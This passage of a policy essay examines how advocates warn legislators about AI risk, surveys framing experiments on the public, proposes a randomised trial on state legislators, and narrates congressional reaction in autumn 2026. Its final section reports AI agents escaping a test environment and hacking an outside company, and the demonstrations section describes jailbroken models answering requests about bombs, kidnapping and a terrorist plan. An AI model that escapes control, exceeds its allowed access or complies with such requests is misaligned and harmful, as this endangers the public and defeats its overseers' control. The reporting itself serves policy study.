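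The listeners' jobs differed too. A British parliamentarian can decide on the spot to sign a statement, but a congressional aide has to consider whether to recommend the idea to a member, who might then have to write a bill, find a co-sponsor from the other party and answer companies that object. British backbenchers do little of this work because the government introduces most of the bills that become law and controls most of the Commons' time. They can support a cause more freely than members of Congress can, but have less power to turn their support into law.

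British ministers, who do have that power, met far more often with industry than with ControlAI. The reviewers found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers. But a government that wants investment from AI companies can ignore 46 MPs quite easily, especially if some belong to other parties.

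ControlAI has since taken its approach to Washington. Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation, reported that it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March. The reviewers add that about one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress in person in nine months. They do not say how many gave their support, so it is unclear whether the British method works there.

Some members of Congress have raised the risk of extinction without prompting from campaigners. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a press report on the website of Rep. Min's office, describes a meeting where Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". One expert answered that he did not think AI would kill us. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected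 national security.

### Demonstrations

Advocates can give a live demonstration without famous signatories or a lesson on neural networks. CivAI, a non-profit founded in 2023, builds software that lets people try out what AI can do, and says it has given more than 100 briefings to government and civil society groups. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reported that CivAI's audiences included state legislators and staff of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

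CivAI's most alarming demonstration concerned biological weapons. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that co-founder Lucas Hansen showed a reporter popular AI models giving what looked like detailed instructions for producing dangerous germs. CivAI held about two dozen private showings in Washington, and Hansen's co-founder, Siddharth Hiregowdara, said staff were shocked. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building to demonstrate a broader range of risks. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* names Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, among the visitors.

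In April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, held a closed session with the House Homeland Security Committee. The centre is funded mainly by the Department of Homeland Security. Members could question AI models that no longer refused harmful requests. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report republished by the committee, describes the session. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. August Pfluger of Texas called the experience "really scary".

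The committee invited the researchers back on 1 September, shortly before the twenty-fifth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. NCITE (2026) reports that one congressional aide obtained a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot, then asked whether to carry it out, and the chatbot said yes. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had not known that such models existed. Pedro Allende, a senior Homeland Security official, said that nothing could replace a member of Congress typing the question and seeing the answer.

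These reactions seem sincere, and the second invitation is better evidence of interest than polite thanks. But a member of Congress who reads instructions for a nuclear bomb cannot judge whether they would work, or how much of the answer was already on the internet. Alexander Titus had raised the problem of already available information with the Senate in 2023. NCITE's session showed that some models will help anyone who asks, but it did not measure uplift, or how much the models add to what people could do without them, which a legislator would need to know to choose a remedy.

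Demonstrations also show misuse more easily than loss of control. A visitor can type a criminal request and see the result in seconds, but a system that slowly works around its developer's limits is much harder to show in a hearing room. The models in NCITE's demonstration obeyed their users, so a lawmaker who saw only this would have good reason to support tougher policing or rules on publishing models, but less reason to worry about a system that disobeys.

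The same committee saw a different kind of demonstration in May, when Anthropic executives showed members how the company's Mythos model finds weaknesses in software. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), officials were also considering which federal agencies should have access to such systems. Mythos can help both attackers and the people who defend government networks, so a member might have left wanting the government to use the model as well as regulate it.

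### How candid to be

Wasil had helped to draft the 2023 extinction statement, but he rarely stressed loss of control in his meetings. He told staff he was working on "global security risks from advanced AI" and included loss of control in a longer list. He later said he would emphasise it more if he held the meetings again. Part of the pressure to be cautious came from his own side. A prominent AI policy specialist had told him not to approach Congress at all, and he found that the community in Washington discouraged people from saying plainly what they believed. He accepted that some of them would lose influence if they were completely frank, but thought the caution had gone too far.

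He later gave a reason related to law. Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology, he says, by making sure the United States masters it before its rivals do. This makes sense if an enemy might get a better weapon, but it could make matters worse if the danger is a system that its own developer cannot control. An aide who hears only that AI threatens national security might reasonably decide that American companies should build it faster, which was roughly JD Vance's position in Paris.

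Advocates who prefer to start with the most persuasive example also have a good case. Green-Lowe thought a ban would probably protect people better than audits, but he saw no way to get one and preferred making some progress on a weaker law to making none. Dario Amodei argued similarly for starting with biological weapons. This approach is honest if the speaker really fears the danger, but it would be dishonest to exaggerate a danger the speaker thinks minor to win support for a law aimed at something else. The Center for AI Policy listed biological weapons among its three main worries, alongside rapid self-improvement by AI and a gradual loss of human power.

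Advocates who say only true things can still lose a lawmaker's trust if the lawmaker later discovers what they left out. García Martínez advises against changing the message from one party to another, because politicians will notice the inconsistency. This is a particular risk for AI advocates, whom critics in Washington already suspected of serving their donors' interests. A campaigner who mentions extinction in the first five minutes has less to hide, but that frankness can also end the conversation before the campaigner has built any trust.

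ControlAI says it informs lawmakers "without mincing words", yet it too adapted its message. It was frank about the danger from the beginning, but asked first for regulation and only later for a ban. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as politicians know the organisation's final aim when they sign. García Martínez compares policy to a building, in which advocates should protect the load-bearing walls and compromise on the windowsills. The ban is presumably one of ControlAI's walls, so a politician who wants only regulation may eventually find that they disagree with the organisation on something essential.

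Both approaches can produce a disappointing law. Green-Lowe complained that the bill that grew out of Mitt Romney's licensing framework covered only misuse, not AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. A broader warning can win agreement that is too vague to use. "Binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" describes both the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed and the much milder one he signed a year later, so a signatory of ControlAI's statement could have supported either.

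On this evidence, advocates can safely be more open about extinction than ControlAI and Wasil were advised to be, at least if they can name respected scientists who share the fear and ask for something modest. The evidence for opening with a demand for a ban is much weaker. ControlAI could learn more by randomly choosing whether each briefing begins with extinction or biological weapons, then comparing how many politicians sign and how many of them later sponsor an amendment.

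## What experiments on framing show

The advocates who briefed lawmakers could not isolate the effect of their warnings, because they also chose whom to meet, what to ask for and when. An experimenter can isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to different messages. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average in party, age and prior interest in AI, so any sizeable difference in their responses probably comes from the message. Most framing experiments about AI have studied the public, and the main one on legislators predates ChatGPT.

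### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They invited the legislators to a webinar on AI that December, and randomly assigned each one to receive one of six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after an error by facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral information and a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website.

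A story raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control email, and factual information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. Legislators in both parties responded about as readily to emails about social and ethical effects as to those about economics and foreign rivalry.

The 30 per cent is a relative increase, and Schiff and Schiff's summary does not give the response rates. If 10 in 100 legislators responded to the control email, then 13 in 100 responded to a story, and a story sent to all 7,300 would get about 220 more responses than the control email. If only 2 in 100 responded to the control email, the gain would be about 44.

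Even 220 extra responses would not show that a story changes policy. A click takes a second, may come from an aide who manages the inbox, and doesn't indicate how the legislator would vote. The control email also contained almost no information about AI, so the main comparison shows that legislators prefer an email with some substance to a think tank's introduction of itself. Stories did not draw more responses than facts. The result is more useful as evidence against the belief that only technical expertise can interest a legislator in AI.

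The finding that both subjects worked equally well is also imprecise, because the experiment could have missed a small difference. If the researchers had divided all 7,300 legislators into two equal groups and 10 per cent of one group had responded, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if about 12 per cent or more of the other group had responded. The experiment also didn't test warnings about biological weapons or human extinction, so its results provide no basis for ranking those warnings.

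Legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond, perhaps because the subject was new to them. That difference may have shrunk, because many states have passed AI laws since 2021 and most legislators have now heard of chatbots.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that a message can get legislators' attention without winning their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. In another experiment, a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation. The response can also depend on party, as Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a trial of materials on mental health. So a story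 that gets a legislator to click on a message about an AI bill could still leave their vote unchanged, or even turn them against the bill.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Zoe Lofgren made a version of this objection to California's SB 1047. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in steps. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, and lets their companies steer the discussion towards the future. Politicians then write bills about future systems, and nobody deals with misinformation, loss of privacy or biased software.

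Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step, because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Their point about cause and effect is sound, though they are not neutral. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people less worried about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

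Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read different content in the same style. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change after people read about existential risks.

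| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

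An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of these would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people take existential risks somewhat more seriously. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest stayed where they were. Worry about present harms did not reliably fall, and in the first experiment it rose. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment matched the critics' prediction, but it narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

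The paper's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results support. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants also read a few headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

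A bigger limitation is that rating dangers doesn't force participants to choose between them. A participant can give two dangers 9 out of 10 each, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to pick one, and critics mostly worry about that kind of choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

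California offers a little evidence on the official agenda. Despite the long fight over SB 1047, the legislature passed more than a dozen bills on present harms, though it might have passed more without that fight. Researchers could look for distraction more directly by checking whether hearings and research grants on bias or privacy decrease when those on catastrophic risk increase.

### Which warning would make people act?

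In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

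The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four messages, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times with different random sets. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. In the simplest form of scoring, a message that appears 100 times and is picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times scores 25. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero. Forcing a choice is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often call nearly all of them important.

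Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well and scored about the same, so their success did not depend on the wording of a single message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

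The scores show which messages respondents preferred, but not how well any of them works. Respondents chose a worst message each time they chose a best one, so some theme must finish last even if all 18 messages would get people to sign petitions, and the top theme might persuade nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not observe whether anyone acted.

People are also poor judges of what will move them to act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about jobs could therefore outperform other messages in a test and still produce few letters to Congress. Children seem a safer topic for campaigners, since parents are unlikely to think that a dangerous chatbot is purely their own responsibility.

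Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Better-written messages might have improved the result for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

They also want a public movement for stricter AI rules, and they work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to come last. But they had already argued on psychological grounds that such warnings fail with most people, and the survey supported the strategy they were recommending.

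Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to warnings about AI. The Zurich participants became more worried after reading about catastrophe, so they do not seem to have avoided thinking about it. Politicians may be even more receptive, judging by the signatures that ControlAI collected.

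Trippenbach and colleagues propose using concern about jobs and children to make AI a political priority, then turning that pressure into general rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These rules would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They accept that politicians might instead stop at something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots.

The plan is plausible for children, because a tester who checks how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager could also check how it responds to a terrorist. It is less convincing for jobs, because the usual remedies for unemployment would not make a dangerous model safer.

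### Victims, benefits and the environment

Extinction is a weak message, perhaps partly because it has no identifiable victims to describe yet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which every story about harm from AI increased readers' concern, but stories about an identifiable person increased it more than stories about large numbers of people. Readers found the individual stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained the difference. The finding is consistent with the role bereaved parents played in defeating the freeze on state AI laws, though they also had powerful allies.

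Frames can change what people want from government as well as how worried they are. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of how AI affects the environment. The positive accounts lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, while the negative ones raised support for regulation. Who delivered the message made little difference. That is surprising given ControlAI's reliance on famous scientists, but people may need an expert's word more for claims about human extinction than for claims about a data centre's electricity use.

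Experiments show that articles stressing either AI's benefits or its risks can influence Americans' opinions of its effects on society. In an earlier test, people who read about AI as a form of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing robots from films had no effect by themselves. These studies compared good news about AI with bad news, but a legislator's office is more likely to face a choice between two alarming messages than between an alarming one and a cheerful one.

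The public's vague idea of AI complicates all this research. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments that included 8,255 American adults. Before the experiments, the institute surveyed 250 people about what they thought AI was, because its earlier research had found that the public did not understand AI well. The researchers wanted a single clear definition to give all participants. Without one, some people who say they worry about AI may be thinking of a chatbot, while others may be thinking of a killer robot.

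Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children worked best when they stressed the risk. The FrameWorks Institute, which advises non-profit groups on communication, draws almost the opposite lesson. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advises against stories of inevitable harm and recommends explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public.

Both could be right, because they have different aims. A frightening message may attract signatures but do little to help people understand a remedy. FrameWorks also collected its data between December 2022 and August 2024, before the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had made the harm to children widely known.

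### Why concern may not change a vote

A warning that raises concern about AI in an experiment may have no effect on an election. Suppose 1,000 voters rate their worry about several issues from 1 to 10, and each gives prices a 9, health care an 8 and AI a 5. They then hear a warning about AI and raise its score to 7. A pollster who asks how concerned they are about AI will find a large increase, but if the pollster asks them to name the country's most important problem, they will all still answer "prices".

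Suppose an even stronger warning makes AI the top issue for 50 of the 1,000. Perhaps 20 of these know what their representative has done about AI, and ten of those disapprove. If six of the ten already planned to vote for the challenger, or think the challenger's AI policy is no better, the warning changes at most four votes, or 0.4 per cent of the total. That could decide a very close race, but few representatives would change their position on a bill because of it.

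These invented numbers overstate the warning's effect. Two points on a ten-point scale is several times larger than any effect in the Zurich experiments. In reality AI also starts from a low position. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced for a climate coalition, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance that March, though AI was rising faster than any other issue. Its importance to voters can clearly change, but news events and rising electricity bills may have changed it more than any advocate's choice of words.

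Salience can also rise without any increase in concern. A campaigner might gain more by giving people who already worry about AI a reason to act, such as a coming vote or a candidate with a clear position, than by frightening them further. Legislators also respond to donors, colleagues and their own consciences as well as to voters. A message that changes no votes among the public could therefore still persuade a legislator in a private meeting, and surveys of the public cannot detect that effect.

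### A decisive test on legislators

None of these experiments randomly assigned legislators or their staff to receive warnings about biological weapons, lost jobs or extinction and then compared what they did. Such an experiment would be practical, because legislators have taken part in demanding ones before. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, gave state legislators research on pending proposals and randomly varied who received what.

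He explained the method in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a Southern state, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random. He could then compare a bill's support among the legislators he had briefed on it with its support among the others. Researchers have also run experiments on politicians in other countries, including the Netherlands and Switzerland (Helfer and Van Aelst, 2020) and Chile (Cruz, 2025, *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*).

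An experiment on AI warnings would need a different design from Zelizer's. Each legislator should receive only one warning, because one who had already heard about extinction would still remember it when hearing about jobs. The same people should deliver all the briefings, which should be equally long and cite equally respected experts. Every briefing should also end with the same request, such as support for a bill that requires independent safety tests. Otherwise the experiment would have the same problem as the advocates' own reports, in which different warnings came with different requests.

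The number of legislators needed depends on how often they respond and how much the warnings differ in effect. The table's figures are for three equal groups and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two of them, corrected for three comparisons. The response rates are illustrative.

| Response to the weaker warning | Response to the stronger warning | Legislators per group | Total |
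|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | about 5,040 | about 15,100 |
| 10% | 13% | about 2,360 | about 7,100 |
| 20% | 26% | about 1,020 | about 3,100 |
| 30% | 45% | about 210 | about 640 |
| 30% | 50% | about 120 | about 360 |

The first three rows show a relative difference of 30 per cent, the size of the effect that Schiff and Schiff found. An email experiment on the country's roughly 7,300 state legislators could detect a difference that size, but only if at least about 10 per cent responded to the weaker warning. Congress has 535 voting members, so an experiment there could detect only a very large difference, even if almost every office took part.

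State legislatures are therefore the better place to start. Meeting thousands of legislators in person would be very expensive, but researchers could email every state legislator one of the three warnings and offer a briefing. They could count how many accept, then use public records to see who sponsors or votes for the bill over the following year. They should also track the legislators who ignored the email, because those who accept a briefing about extinction may be unusual.

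A fourth group could receive an ordinary briefing about AI without a warning, to test whether any of the warnings works better than plain information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts that used this kind of comparison. Each expert read either one of three texts about technological dangers or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. However, adding a fourth group would leave fewer people in each of the others.

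Asking everyone to support the same bill would show how much the warning itself matters, but the bill may suit some warnings better than others. A safety test is an obvious answer to biological weapons but a strange one to unemployment. A second experiment could pair each warning with a bill that suits it, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA or a requirement to report layoffs. This would show what kind of law an advocate is likely to get by using each warning.

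Legislators also talk to one another, so some would hear about a warning the researchers gave a colleague. This would make the effects of the three warnings look more alike than they are. Timing matters too, because a warning about machines that escape control might do badly in a quiet year and very well a month after a real incident. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment before anyone could treat its result as general.

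If warnings about extinction won about as many sponsors for the testing bill as warnings about biological weapons did, advocates who fear extinction could say so without losing much support. If extinction warnings won far fewer, those advocates would have a reason to start with weapons. Finding no difference would be informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect one that mattered.

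## The alarm in Congress in autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. People worried about loss of control had long warned that one might escape its developer's limits. Yet Congress reacted much more visibly in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and dozens of members called for urgent action. By early December, members had made many proposals, but Congress had not passed a law.

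### Warnings from April to August

In April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at getting past computer security that it let only selected customers use it. At the roundtable, Eli Crane of Arizona asked his question about humanity's destruction, but his colleagues raised a range of other concerns. The Associated Press reported that one member asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and another about fake pornography. A third feared that a model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

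Maxwell Frost of Florida, the youngest member of Congress, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined finding "the house is on fire" ten years later. His prediction was reasonable, because the members were plainly uneasy but had not settled on a problem that a bill could address.

The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website programmers use to share their code. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an investigation on 26 August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its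 models had hacked into outside organisations.

The administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, though industry observers doubted it would have much force. Congress was taking up AI, but without urgency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a broad AI bill called the FRONTIER Act that summer. In the first days of September, Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to discuss a special committee on AI.

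### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced that he had quit, giving up his shares. In a post on X, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build systems that improve themselves. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

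Members of Congress responded within a day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China. Bernie Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said on a daytime television show that "this is scary stuff". The Wall Street Journal reported these reactions in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

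On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Coxon had just left, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed with him.

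Amodei had also changed his main example. In 2023 he told senators about biological weapons and treated loss of control as a more distant danger. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that he now feared AI agents acting together could seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months.

Shares in AI companies fell worldwide on Monday 14 September, the day Congress returned from its summer recess. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The House had four working days left before it broke for the election campaign.

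### Why the resignation did more than the attack

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That is doubtful if taken literally, since Stuart Russell testified to the Senate in July 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year so he could talk about the risks. But Coxon had come straight from a company building the most advanced models, and people who still worked there said they shared his fear. If they had contradicted him, politicians could have treated the post as one man's opinion.

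Giving up shares also made Coxon harder to dismiss. ControlAI had pointed to similar sacrifices by other employees when British parliamentarians suspected a sales pitch. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have given up less than some of the others, but it is still hard to see how the post could have been an advertisement.

The attack was a weak focusing event by comparison, because news of it came out gradually. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days afterward, OpenAI identified the attackers later, and the detailed reports appeared in late August, when Congress was away. The victim was a company that few voters had heard of, and nobody was injured. To understand the danger, people had to know what a test environment is and why it matters that a model got out of one. Anyone could understand Coxon's sentence, and reporters could quote it whole.

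His timing also helped. He resigned six days before members returned to Washington and eight weeks before the midterm elections, while they were looking for things to say to voters. The same post in early August might have been forgotten before anyone could hold a hearing.

But the attack mattered more than this comparison suggests, because it gave members something to investigate once the post had caught their attention. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Josh Hawley told Altman that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, by then almost two months old, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman asking for information about it. When the two senators asked their leaders the following week for a vote on their AI bill, they cited the attack as evidence, writing that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about what such systems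 could do, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The most likely explanation is that the resignation gave politicians an occasion to speak and the attack gave them evidence. When researchers warned of extinction in 2023, they gave legislators no recent example of a system escaping control, and Blumenthal guessed that Altman's warning might be about jobs. Nobody can separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Amodei's essay four days later, though Luna, Khanna and the others had spoken before the essay appeared. Their quick response is also weak evidence of commitment, since it takes only a minute to post a call for a special session on X, and Luna had no power to convene one.

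Some Republicans offered another explanation, that the warnings had been planned. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Those groups had some ties to people at Anthropic. Coxon said the decision was his own. Coordination might explain why several employees spoke up so quickly, but it would not show whether they were right. They worked together and already held this view, which would explain the timing too.

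### Members who were not persuaded

The senior Democrat on a House committee, who would not be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. The remark supports the advocates in Washington who avoid talking about extinction. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee, partly so that it could do the work instead of the lawmaker's own staff.

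House Republicans were more suspicious of the companies' motives. Troy Downing of Montana, a former New York University research scientist, pointed out that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at his own company. "So there's something else going on there," he told Fox News Digital (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). Brad Knott of North Carolina thought large companies might want regulation to suppress smaller competitors.

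A reasonable answer to Downing's question is that a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals while the danger remains, so an executive can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop first. That answer would be more convincing if executives specified which rule they would accept. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and other companies welcomed oversight in public but at times warned privately against measures they considered too burdensome. Knott's suspicion is also fair, since audits cost a small developer proportionally more. Most of the bills addressed this by covering only the most advanced models, which small companies rarely build.

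President Trump suspected the companies for a different reason. In a post on 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt it if strongly applied, and he described talk of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX". He wrote in another post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Knott thought regulation would enrich the big companies, while Trump thought it would ruin them, but either belief is a reason to vote against it. Obernolte, who led the House's work on AI, interpreted the president's comments as an attack on excessive regulation and said he agreed with that. He still wanted Congress to act before a "Chernobyl moment" hurt people.

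Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race with China and so threaten "every single American". JD Vance had made the same argument in Paris, and Johnson used it against a specific demand from Luna, a member of his own party. Johnson proposed that Congress meet the heads of the AI companies, and the only AI-related bill he planned to bring to the floor that week was a narrow one on data centres.

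His argument is strongest against a pause that binds American companies alone. It is much weaker against a requirement to test models or report accidents, which would slow a developer only a little. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, made this point when he told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race.

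Senators made both arguments on the Senate floor on 16 September. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch". Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip most of its procedure, but a single objection defeats the request. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

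Paul found a real drafting problem, though a narrow definition of "advanced" would solve most of it. The exchange also showed that fear of loss of control did not fall neatly along party lines, since both senators are Republicans and both treated the danger as at least worth studying.

### What the proposals name as the danger

The proposal with the best chance of passing had not been published. Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the negotiators also hoped to let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain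 risks.

A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. It was unclear what counted as reasonable.

Cruz described the bill as one about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". One of the aides who spoke to Reuters gave the same example, a person using AI to design such a weapon. The most senior negotiators were still talking about weapons at the height of an alarm about runaway agents. If the final text had followed Cruz's description, it would not have covered the July attack, which involved no such weapon and no human attacker.

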